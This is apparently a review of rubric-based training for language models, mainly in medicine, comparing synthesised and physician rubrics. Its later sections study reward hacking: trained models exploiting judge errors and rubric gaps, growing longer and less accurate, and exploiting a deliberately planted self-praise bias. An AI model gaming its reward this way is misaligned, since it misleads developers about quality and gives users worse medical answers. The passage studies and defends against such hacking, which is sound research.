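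Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. When they put the rubric in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B met 78% of the weighted criteria on medical questions, compared with 33% without it. They train the model to behave more as it would with the rubric in view:

1. The model writes one answer from the question alone.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question, the rubric and the answer up to each token, and gives probabilities for the next token.
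3. The algorithm adjusts the model to bring its own probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy.

The quantity to minimise is the average, over all tokens, of:

D( π_S(next token | question, answer so far), π_T(next token | question, rubric, answer so far) )

Here π_S is the model in training, π_T is the frozen copy, and D is a clipped form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the model has written "Have a doctor look at your leg", the frozen copy, which has the rubric, might give a high probability to "today" as the next word and a low one to "if". The model thus learns which word to change, whereas GRPO gives the same advantage to the whole text.

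GRPO with 16 answers per question and five passes through the data needs 80 judge calls per question, or about 1.0 million for the 12,519 medical questions. Self-distillation needs no judge calls, and the model writes one answer instead of 16 each time it trains on a question.

Across four models, the average gains from self-distillation were close to those from GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a stronger judge, GRPO scored 39.2 on science questions, compared with 35.9 for self-distillation. Most of these results come from single training runs, so Rezaei and colleagues treat differences of less than one point as ties.

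The method depends on how well the original model can use a rubric. On the medical questions, training recovered only about 20% of the improvement from putting the rubric in the prompt. A developer can measure that improvement before training and choose another method if it is small.

Self-distillation avoids the judge's errors but not the rubric's. If the rubric contains a wrong dose, the frozen copy will tend to follow it as readily as a right one. The method also leaves no record of verdicts that a developer could check for errors.

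### Revising an answer with a rubric

A model can also use a rubric to revise a draft before the user sees it, without changing its parameters. Lyu and colleagues' revision tool raised scores on HealthBench Hard for each model they tested, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Cook and colleagues report that a model revises better when guided by its own checklist verdicts than when simply asked to correct itself.

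For the calf question, a failed criterion such as "Tells the user to have a clinician examine the leg today" specifies exactly what the model should add. A developer who finds a faulty principle can correct it at once, whereas correcting a trained model may require more training. But every revision makes the user's request take longer and cost more.

*Autorubric* uses the verdicts to revise a model's standing instructions rather than its individual answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote reviews of ten scientific papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the average score was 0.47. After a model rewrote the instruction once, using the failed criteria as feedback, the average rose to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for an instruction prepared by experts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new reviews, the rewritten instruction scored 0.74 and the experts' instruction 0.78.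 The rewrite clearly improved on the vague instruction, but ten papers are too few to show whether it matched the experts' version.

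## Measuring whether synthesised rubrics can replace human labels

Researchers can measure how much human input helps by training copies of one model on the same questions with different rubrics. Lyu and colleagues compared physician-corrected rubrics to rubrics made from principles. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that physicians wrote to synthesised ones. In both experiments, models trained with the best synthesised rubrics scored about as well on HealthBench as models trained with the human ones, but those synthesised rubrics still relied on physicians' work.

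### Drafts, corrections and principles

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their 7,034 questions three times, once with GPT-5.1's draft rubrics, once with those drafts as corrected by physicians, and once with rubrics made from the 119 principles. A fourth run added the 16,872 questions that no physician had labelled. They tested the models on HealthBench, Arena-Hard and LLMEval-Med, a medical test drawn from health records and expert-designed cases.

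| Test | Before training | Drafts | Corrected rubrics | Principles | Principles, more questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| LLMEval-Med, language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
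| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 61.3 |

On HealthBench Hard, the drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points the model gained with corrected rubrics. On the full HealthBench they account for only 6.3 of 10.4 points, so the physicians' corrections helped more there. The model trained on rubrics made from principles matched the one trained on corrected rubrics on the full HealthBench and scored 1.5 points higher on HealthBench Hard, but it scored 1.0 to 4.3 points lower on all five other measures. With the added questions, it scored higher than the model trained on corrected rubrics on every measure except reasoning and language understanding.

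The drafts did better on safety than the corrected rubrics or the principles. All the safety scores for Lyu and colleagues' own models match a whole number of correct answers out of 109, so the test probably has 109 items. That would mean 93 correct answers for the drafts, 89 for the corrected rubrics and 88 for the principles. A lead of four or five answers could easily be chance. Still, the scores do not support the paper's statement that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

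Creative writing improved the most, although all the training questions were medical. Lyu and colleagues conclude that models learn general skills from rubrics, such as keeping track of what the user wants. The model may also have learned to write fuller answers, which judges tend to like on any subject. If so, fuller answers also explain part of the medical gain.

GPT-5.1 wrote the draft rubrics to explain physicians' preferences, so the drafts column depends on human labels. Comparing the drafts with the corrected rubrics therefore measures only what editing adds to those preferences. The experiment has no baseline for unlabelled questions, in which GPT-5.1 would write rubrics from the questions alone.

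The principles have a similar advantage on the original 7,034 questions, because they summarise corrected rubrics for those questions. The added questions are a better test of whether the principles work for new questions. But the fourth run changed both the number and the source of the questions, and no run used the added questions with rubrics written without principles. The improvement could therefore come from the principles, the greater variety of questions, or added questions that happen to resemble those in HealthBench.

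### More questions with the same computation

Lyu and colleagues tested the variety of questions separately. They drew between 1,000 and 20,000 questions from the combined set and gave each run the same amount of computation, enough for two passes through 20,000 questions. A run with 5,000 questions therefore made eight passes, and one with 1,000 made 40. The score on HealthBench Hard rose with every increase in the number of questions, with most of the gain between 1,000 and 5,000.

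This is a good argument for using unlabelled questions. A developer with rubrics for 1,000 questions would gain more from synthesising rubrics for several thousand new questions than from repeating the original 1,000, but should expect a smaller gain if they already had rubrics for 10,000.

The main runs are harder to reconcile with this result. The researchers used batches of 64 and stopped each run when performance levelled off, typically within 20 updates. If a batch means 64 questions, 20 updates cover at most 1,280 questions, or 18% of the original 7,034. A run that short would leave most of the questions unused, so adding 16,872 more could help only by changing which ones the model was trained on. The fixed budget in the test of question count allows about 625 updates.

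Early stopping also makes the scores harder to interpret. If the researchers judged the levelling-off on HealthBench, they used the test itself to choose a favourable stopping point. A model that stops after 20 updates has had little time to learn to exploit weaknesses in its rubrics, so corrected rubrics and principles that look equal at that point might lead to different results after hundreds of updates.

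### Physicians' rubrics, reference answers and questions alone

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same HealthBench questions they used to test parts of the rubric. These questions come with physicians' rubrics, so model-written rubrics could be compared with them directly. This time o3-mini wrote rubrics both with and without a reference answer, and the judge gave each response a single overall rating.

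| What guided the training | Human input for each question | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | Expert answer | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | None | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthesised rubric, question only | None | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | Rubric | 34.8% |
| Synthesised rubric, from a reference answer | Reference answer | 35.9% |

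For unlabelled questions, the most important comparison is between the two rows with no human input. Adding a synthesised rubric raised the score by 8.1 points over a plain rating. The rubric also did as well as direct comparison with a reference answer, which requires someone to supply an answer to every question. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better than scoring against a reference, but a gap of 0.3 points does not support this.

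The model trained on rubrics synthesised with reference answers scored 1.1 points higher than the model trained on the physicians' rubrics. This is surprising because physicians in the same project wrote the test rubrics, so a model trained on the physicians' criteria should learn their priorities. The synthesised rubrics may have worked better because o3-mini wrote criteria that were easier for the judge to apply.

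The 35.9% result still depends on human labels. Clinicians had approved an ideal answer for 4,203 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions, and writing or checking such an answer may take a physician as long as writing a rubric.

In a further test, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics from about 4,000 questions without references.

| Rubric generator | HealthBench score of the trained model |
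|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

The researchers conclude that more capable generators usually write better rubrics. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but the 7B Qwen model did slightly better than the 32B one. GPT-4o's rubrics came within 0.6 points of the physicians' rubrics without human input on individual questions. All six generators are now old, and a current model would probably have more of the medical knowledge that o3-mini had to take from the reference answers.

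### Why the results suggest different things about human input

Gunjal and colleagues found that the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0% without reference answers, and they conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that physicians can stop working on individual questions once they have helped write the principles. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments removed different things.

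The reference answer was the only medical content o3-mini was given, so removing it left the model with none. GPT-5.1 always had some. It had two answers and a verdict from physicians for the drafts, and about 23 principles per question for the later rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues therefore measured the difference between some expert information and none, while Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of supplying it.

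GPT-5.1 is also a much stronger model than o3-mini, so it needed a reference less to get its facts right. The principles mainly supplied emphasis and good habits, such as stating when to seek care, and HealthBench gives many points for these habits. A generator with principles but no reference might do much worse on a test where most of the points depended on giving the correct dose.

Human preferences can also help train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses them this way for rubrics that grade long research reports. A research agent trained with these rubrics scored higher in every category of the test than agents trained with GPT-5's rubrics for each question or with human-written rubrics that applied the same criteria to every question.

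The trained generator did not transfer well to medicine. Tkachenko and colleagues gave it HealthBench questions with sample answers and expert-written examples, then used its rubrics to rank new answers. These rankings had a correlation of 0.279 with those from the physicians' rubrics, while their own method reached 0.388 with the same material. Developers who use preferences in this way should probably collect them in the field where the model will work.

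### How large a difference has to be

Lyu and colleagues give no error bars for their main results, nor do Gunjal and colleagues for their comparison of human and synthesised rubrics. A newer experiment by Tkachenko and colleagues gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with those from a competing method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. On 500 other questions, with three answers to each, the Rubricon model scored 3.15 points higher, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 4.27, or about 1.1 points either way.

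On 1,000 questions with one answer each, a similar interval would extend 0.8 to 1.3 points either way, depending on whether the scores vary more between questions or between answers to the same question. On all 5,000 HealthBench questions, the interval would be less than half as wide.

| Comparison | Test questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric from the question alone, over a rating without a rubric | 1,000 | 8.1 |
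| Corrected rubrics over drafts, full HealthBench | 5,000 | 4.1 |
| Reference answer over none | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| Corrected rubrics over drafts, HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Principles over corrected rubrics, HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Synthesised rubrics with references over physicians' rubrics | 1,000 | 1.1 |

The differences in the top three rows are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The other three are close to the margin of error. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which can matter just as much. Gunjal and colleagues report two scores for apparently the same recipe, and these differ by 1.3 points, which is more than the difference between human and synthesised rubrics. It is therefore fair to read both papers as showing that synthesised rubrics are about as good as human supervision, but not that they are better.

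The missing intervals matter most for the claim that principles can replace corrections. To show that two methods are equivalent, a developer has to rule out a difference large enough to matter. They might, for example, accept a loss of up to two points and repeat each run five times to see whether the loss could be larger. Emergencies would need a separate limit, because a serious loss there could occur even if the average loss were acceptable.

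Tkachenko and colleagues trained no model on the physicians' rubrics, so their result does not show how close Rubricon comes to human work. Their rubric generator also received expert-written example answers. They still recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

### When the test resembles the training signal

A model trained with rubrics learns to satisfy checklists. If the test is also a checklist graded by a language model, the score can rise because the trained model has become good at this kind of test. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so any habit that this judge overrates would raise both scores. Lyu and colleagues used different judges, but chose the training judge because it agreed well with the HealthBench judge. Tkachenko and colleagues also used one judge for both training and evaluation,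 but Rubricon's advantage remained when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 rescored the final answers.

Changing the judge does not help if the criteria miss the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but cut its score on the consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of the training, by more than half. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, so the difference comes from what the criteria cover.

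HealthBench scores based on question-specific criteria are also the main medical evidence in the papers that compare human and synthesised rubrics. Such a score can rise while a model gets worse at handling the most important decision, even when every question has a physician's rubric. The models of Lyu and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues did not necessarily get worse, since they trained under different conditions, and whole-rubric ratings like those Gunjal and colleagues used recovered nearly 40% of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But a comparison of human and synthesised rubrics should include the consensus criteria, because a synthesised rubric could match a human one on breadth and do worse on emergencies.

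Exams with fixed answers are another check, because they need no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4B model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6 while its HealthBench score rose. An 8B model gained five points on HealthBench and stayed level on MedQA. This suggests the training changed how the models present answers more than what they know about medicine. Lyu and colleagues similarly say their own method improves helpfulness and safety more than reasoning.

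Asking a judge to compare answers without a rubric gives less stable results. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed two judges pairs of answers from the untrained and trained models. The figures are the shares of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
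| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after training. Their verdicts on science were nearly opposite, so a developer who used only one judge would have trusted the result too much.

Clinicians can avoid this problem by choosing between answers without knowing which model wrote them. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, uses this design to compare its rubric-trained 8B model with GPT-5. It also checks which model judges agree with the clinicians' choices. A comparison with GPT-5 can show whether the finished model is useful, but testing whether its rubrics were as good as human ones would require blinded comparisons between copies of the same model trained on each kind of rubric.

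### The 2025 comparisons and current models

Lyu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on the full set of questions. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 15.0 to 33.4, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 31.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.5 and DeepSeek-R1 at 15.1. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, scored slightly higher at 34.7. An open model of moderate size could therefore match the leading general models of 2025 on this test, but these results are little evidence of how it would compare with the leading models of late 2026.

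Newer work has scored much higher than these experiments. On the full HealthBench, the 14B model that Li and colleagues trained for *RubricHub* reached 69.3, and Lyu and colleagues' 30B model reached 59.5. The percentage gains that Tkachenko and colleagues report imply that their 9B model rose from about 61 to 73. They tested it only on single-turn questions with at least ten criteria, so these scores are not comparable with the others.

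OpenAI still uses HealthBench. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on the benchmark, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) covers both HealthBench and a separate MentalHealthBench. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, evaluations of leading models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers. Scores with this penalty cannot be compared with 2025 scores that lack it. The penalty could also change the ranking of training methods, since a long rubric that rewards broad coverage would lose some of its advantage.

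### Use in production

Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production models whose training uses rubrics, but note that the developers only partly document this. Lyu and colleagues also cite Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 as an example of rubric-based training. Published accounts of other systems give more detail about how much human work remains.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method that departs furthest from ordinary preference training. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with rubric-guided training data and a judge that reasons in words. The model being trained is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judging together. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of varied human annotations. In describing the method, DeepSeek does not say whether people or models write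 the rubrics, and it reports no comparison with a separate judge. If the model has a false belief about a medicine, it may include the error in its answer and then approve it as the judge.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that combines fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges, because each has a different weakness. Rules cover only what a program can check, reward models are easier to exploit, and language-model judges give noisier scores. The developers divide the goals for general conversation into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the particular task, and treat correctness as a precondition for the other two. They also use answers by skilled human writers as models of style, because they found that training on model output alone leads to wordy and formulaic text. The three goals are broad, and the description does not mention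 a synthesised rubric for each question.

The clearest evidence of a benefit to users comes from Yuanbao Search, Tencent's AI search engine. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used synthesised rubrics to train the parts of the system that find, rank and select web documents, but not the separate model that writes the answer.

Their rubrics describe what a good set of documents contains:

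1. ChatGPT, Claude and GLM each search the web and answer the user's query. A model extracts criteria from the answers and merges them into a general outline.
2. A model reads the top 15 documents from the existing search system and turns the outline into specific criteria, including faults to avoid. For a query about a tablet computer, "Performance" might become a particular speed increase over the previous version.
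3. The system checks names, numbers and time-sensitive facts in the criteria against search results.

Training on these rubrics directly would take too much computation for a search engine, so a large model used them to grade a sample of documents from 0 to 3. A 4B model learned to imitate the grades and labelled millions more documents. Finally, an 8B model learned with GRPO to choose three to eight documents from about twenty, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored each set against the rubric.

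Lu and colleagues checked the rubrics against people's choices in 2,000 pairs of document sets. A judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the criteria for faults and to 74.3% without the details from the 15 documents. Weighting the criteria equally barely changed agreement, which was 79.0%. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria for faults had only a small effect in medicine. Perhaps the effect was larger here because a model that has the actual documents can name real faults instead of guessing at them.

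Tencent then tested the new system on 5% of its traffic for 14 days. Reviewers compared old and new answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which was which. They judged the new answer better more often than worse, by 8.52 percentage points. If half the comparisons were ties, the true difference probably lies between 4 and 13 points. Because people judged the final answers, this test avoids the problem of using rubrics to evaluate a system trained with them.

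The system that Tencent replaced had learned mainly from clicks and other user behaviour, so the test shows that synthesised rubrics can improve on those signals, but not that they can replace expert judgments. People still wrote an initial set of rubrics and labelled the examples for the ranking model's final round of training.

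## Finding and limiting exploitation of the judge and the rubric

During training, the reward can rise without the answers getting better. Sometimes the judge gives credit for content that an answer does not contain. For example, an answer about the swollen calf might say to see a doctor if the pain gets worse, and the judge might pass it on the criterion that requires an examination today. In other cases the judge is right about every criterion, but the rubric omits something that matters. An answer could meet every criterion in the calf rubric and still put the urgent advice after two pages of general information. A more accurate judge would catch the false credit but not the omission, because it would still score answers against the same rubric.

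### Comparing the training judge with a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation of both the judge and the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using the synthesised rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject they trained twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and kept all other settings the same.

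The judges were chosen by comparing the verdicts of several candidates with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In this table, false credit is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate passed a criterion and the panel did not.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | False credit, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
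|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The panel was not involved in training and graded the same answers with the same rubrics afterwards, so any difference between its scores and the training judge's comes from the judges.

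### The exploitation rate

Every 25 updates, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions. They then looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria for the calf question: the same-day examination (weight 5), the ambulance advice (5), the blood clot (3) and the strained muscle (1). If the ambulance advice is the only credit that all three panel judges reject, the rate is 5/14, or 36%. A credit that only two of the three reject does not count toward the rate, so the measure is conservative.

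| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because real improvements become rarer as training goes on and random errors make up a larger share of the new credit. But the answers did get worse by other measures. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by update 200 and fell to 27.7 by update 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and was still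 at 31.6 at the last check. Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but the second half of the run undid about a fifth of the HealthBench gain. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of false credit. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the judge's mistake in each case, and a smaller model sorted these explanations. The examples here are invented.

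| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion requires a same-day examination and a warning against massage, and the answer gives only the first |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to name a blood clot, and the answer only mentions "a serious cause" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires an examination today, and the answer discusses when people should see a doctor |

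In almost a third of cases, the criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one, which is a good reason to test one thing per criterion.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training. Before training starts, a developer can therefore look for criteria that lead to these errors.

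Both judges and the panel also had instructions to accept a single example when a criterion lists several after "such as" or "including". An answer could therefore pass "Names danger signs, including breathlessness and chest pain" by mentioning only one of them. The exploitation rate does not capture this leniency, because the panel followed the same instructions.

### When the judge is right and the answers still get worse

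Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model with the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without rubrics. Leaving out ties, the panel switched from the trained model to the original on 304 of 432 prompts when the rubrics were removed.

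The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers contained more statements, and so more wrong ones. When the model met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to have more errors, but the share of wrong statements hardly changed.

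The rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. Askell and Carlsmith worried that a model would learn this habit from rigid rules.

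The rubric-free judges had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions may explain some of the preference for the original model, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench and science questions. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to correctness and prohibitions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on 57% of the questions that did not end in a tie. On science questions, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

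### How far to trust the panel

The reference panel consists of language models, so the researchers checked it against experts' pass-or-fail marks on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. They scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for passes and for failures. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80 in both subjects, so it agreed with the experts as well as the panel did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

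Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. As in Kohli's panel of nine judges, some of this agreement probably reflects shared mistakes. In some cases counted as exploitation of the strong judge, that judge may have been right and the panel wrong. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4 models, and answers from a model that has learned to score well with a judge may be harder to grade. The difference between the two judges is therefore better established than any single exploitation rate.

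### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the start visible by giving the judge a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as:

reward = ordinary judge's score + α × bonus

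The ordinary judge uses the rubric. A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use the blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them by chance.

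The researchers tracked the average gap between the full reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first update where both exceeded their thresholds, trying 12 pairs of thresholds and using the most common result. The odds ratio in the table, calculated from the first 60 updates, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

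| Dataset and feature | Start of hacking (update) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Hacking generally started later when the feature was less common in good answers. If good answers often have the feature, ordinary training already makes it more frequent, so the model finds the bonus sooner. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it matters for monitoring because a run can appear normal for 450 updates before hacking starts.

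Exploitation can also leave the model worse than it was before training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log. It is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses which shortcut the model is using, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down when it started. The best version's estimate of the start was off by 20 updates on average and by 82 at worst. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. Real judges have several biases at once, which are harder to separate.

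### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to tell when training with a weak judge has stopped helping. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then compute how probable the model finds these answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

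The gap is normally negative. For example, if the averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap closer to zero means the model has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising to the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint chosen by training reward.

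The signal works only if the model can follow a rubric in its prompt. The model could do so in the runs with the weak judge, where the panel scored its answers with the rubric in the prompt at least 0.75 in medicine and at least 0.65 in science. The signal also cannot reveal what the rubric omits, because its target answers follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model.

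### Better judges and exact checks

Using a better judge is the most direct way to reduce false credit. In medicine, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B kept the exploitation rate at or below 21%. Overall quality still fell, but by less than half as much. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, but a developer may not need the largest model. GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of it, while the slightly larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false credit in about a third of its verdicts.

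Some criteria need less judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. That model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets a reward of zero, whatever else it contains. The researchers tested the method on questions about images. Across three training datasets, average scores on 15 benchmarks were 77.7 to 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. In medicine, such a check could confirm that an answer states the dose in the rubric, but if the rubric's dose were wrong, the check would still require it.

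### Dropping criteria at random

Synthesised rubrics often contain criteria that a model can satisfy by habit. For example, RubricHub has a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get the injury nursemaid's elbow. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires the answer to use each of two names for the injury at least twice.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such habits less reliable. At each update, a program removes a random share of the criteria from every rubric, leaving at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for every answer to a question, so the comparison within the group stays fair. The method needs no extra judge calls.

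GPT-4o-mini was the judge during Qwen3-8B's training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen3-8B's test answers every 20 updates. The table gives Sonnet's scores. The later averages cover updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, later average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
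| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline after the peak but hardly raises the peak. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have a better model than one who used dropout and continued to update 600. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't often check the model with a better judge.

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the later HealthBench Hard average to 27.7, below the run without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to an even lower average, 27.0, perhaps because it increased the reward from the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

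Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. At the same dropout rate, it added 0.8 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and every run used the same weak judge. Because criteria are removed at random, the model is also not penalized on some updates for omitting the most important advice. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from removal but did not test this.

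### Grouping criteria so that easy ones cannot offset critical ones

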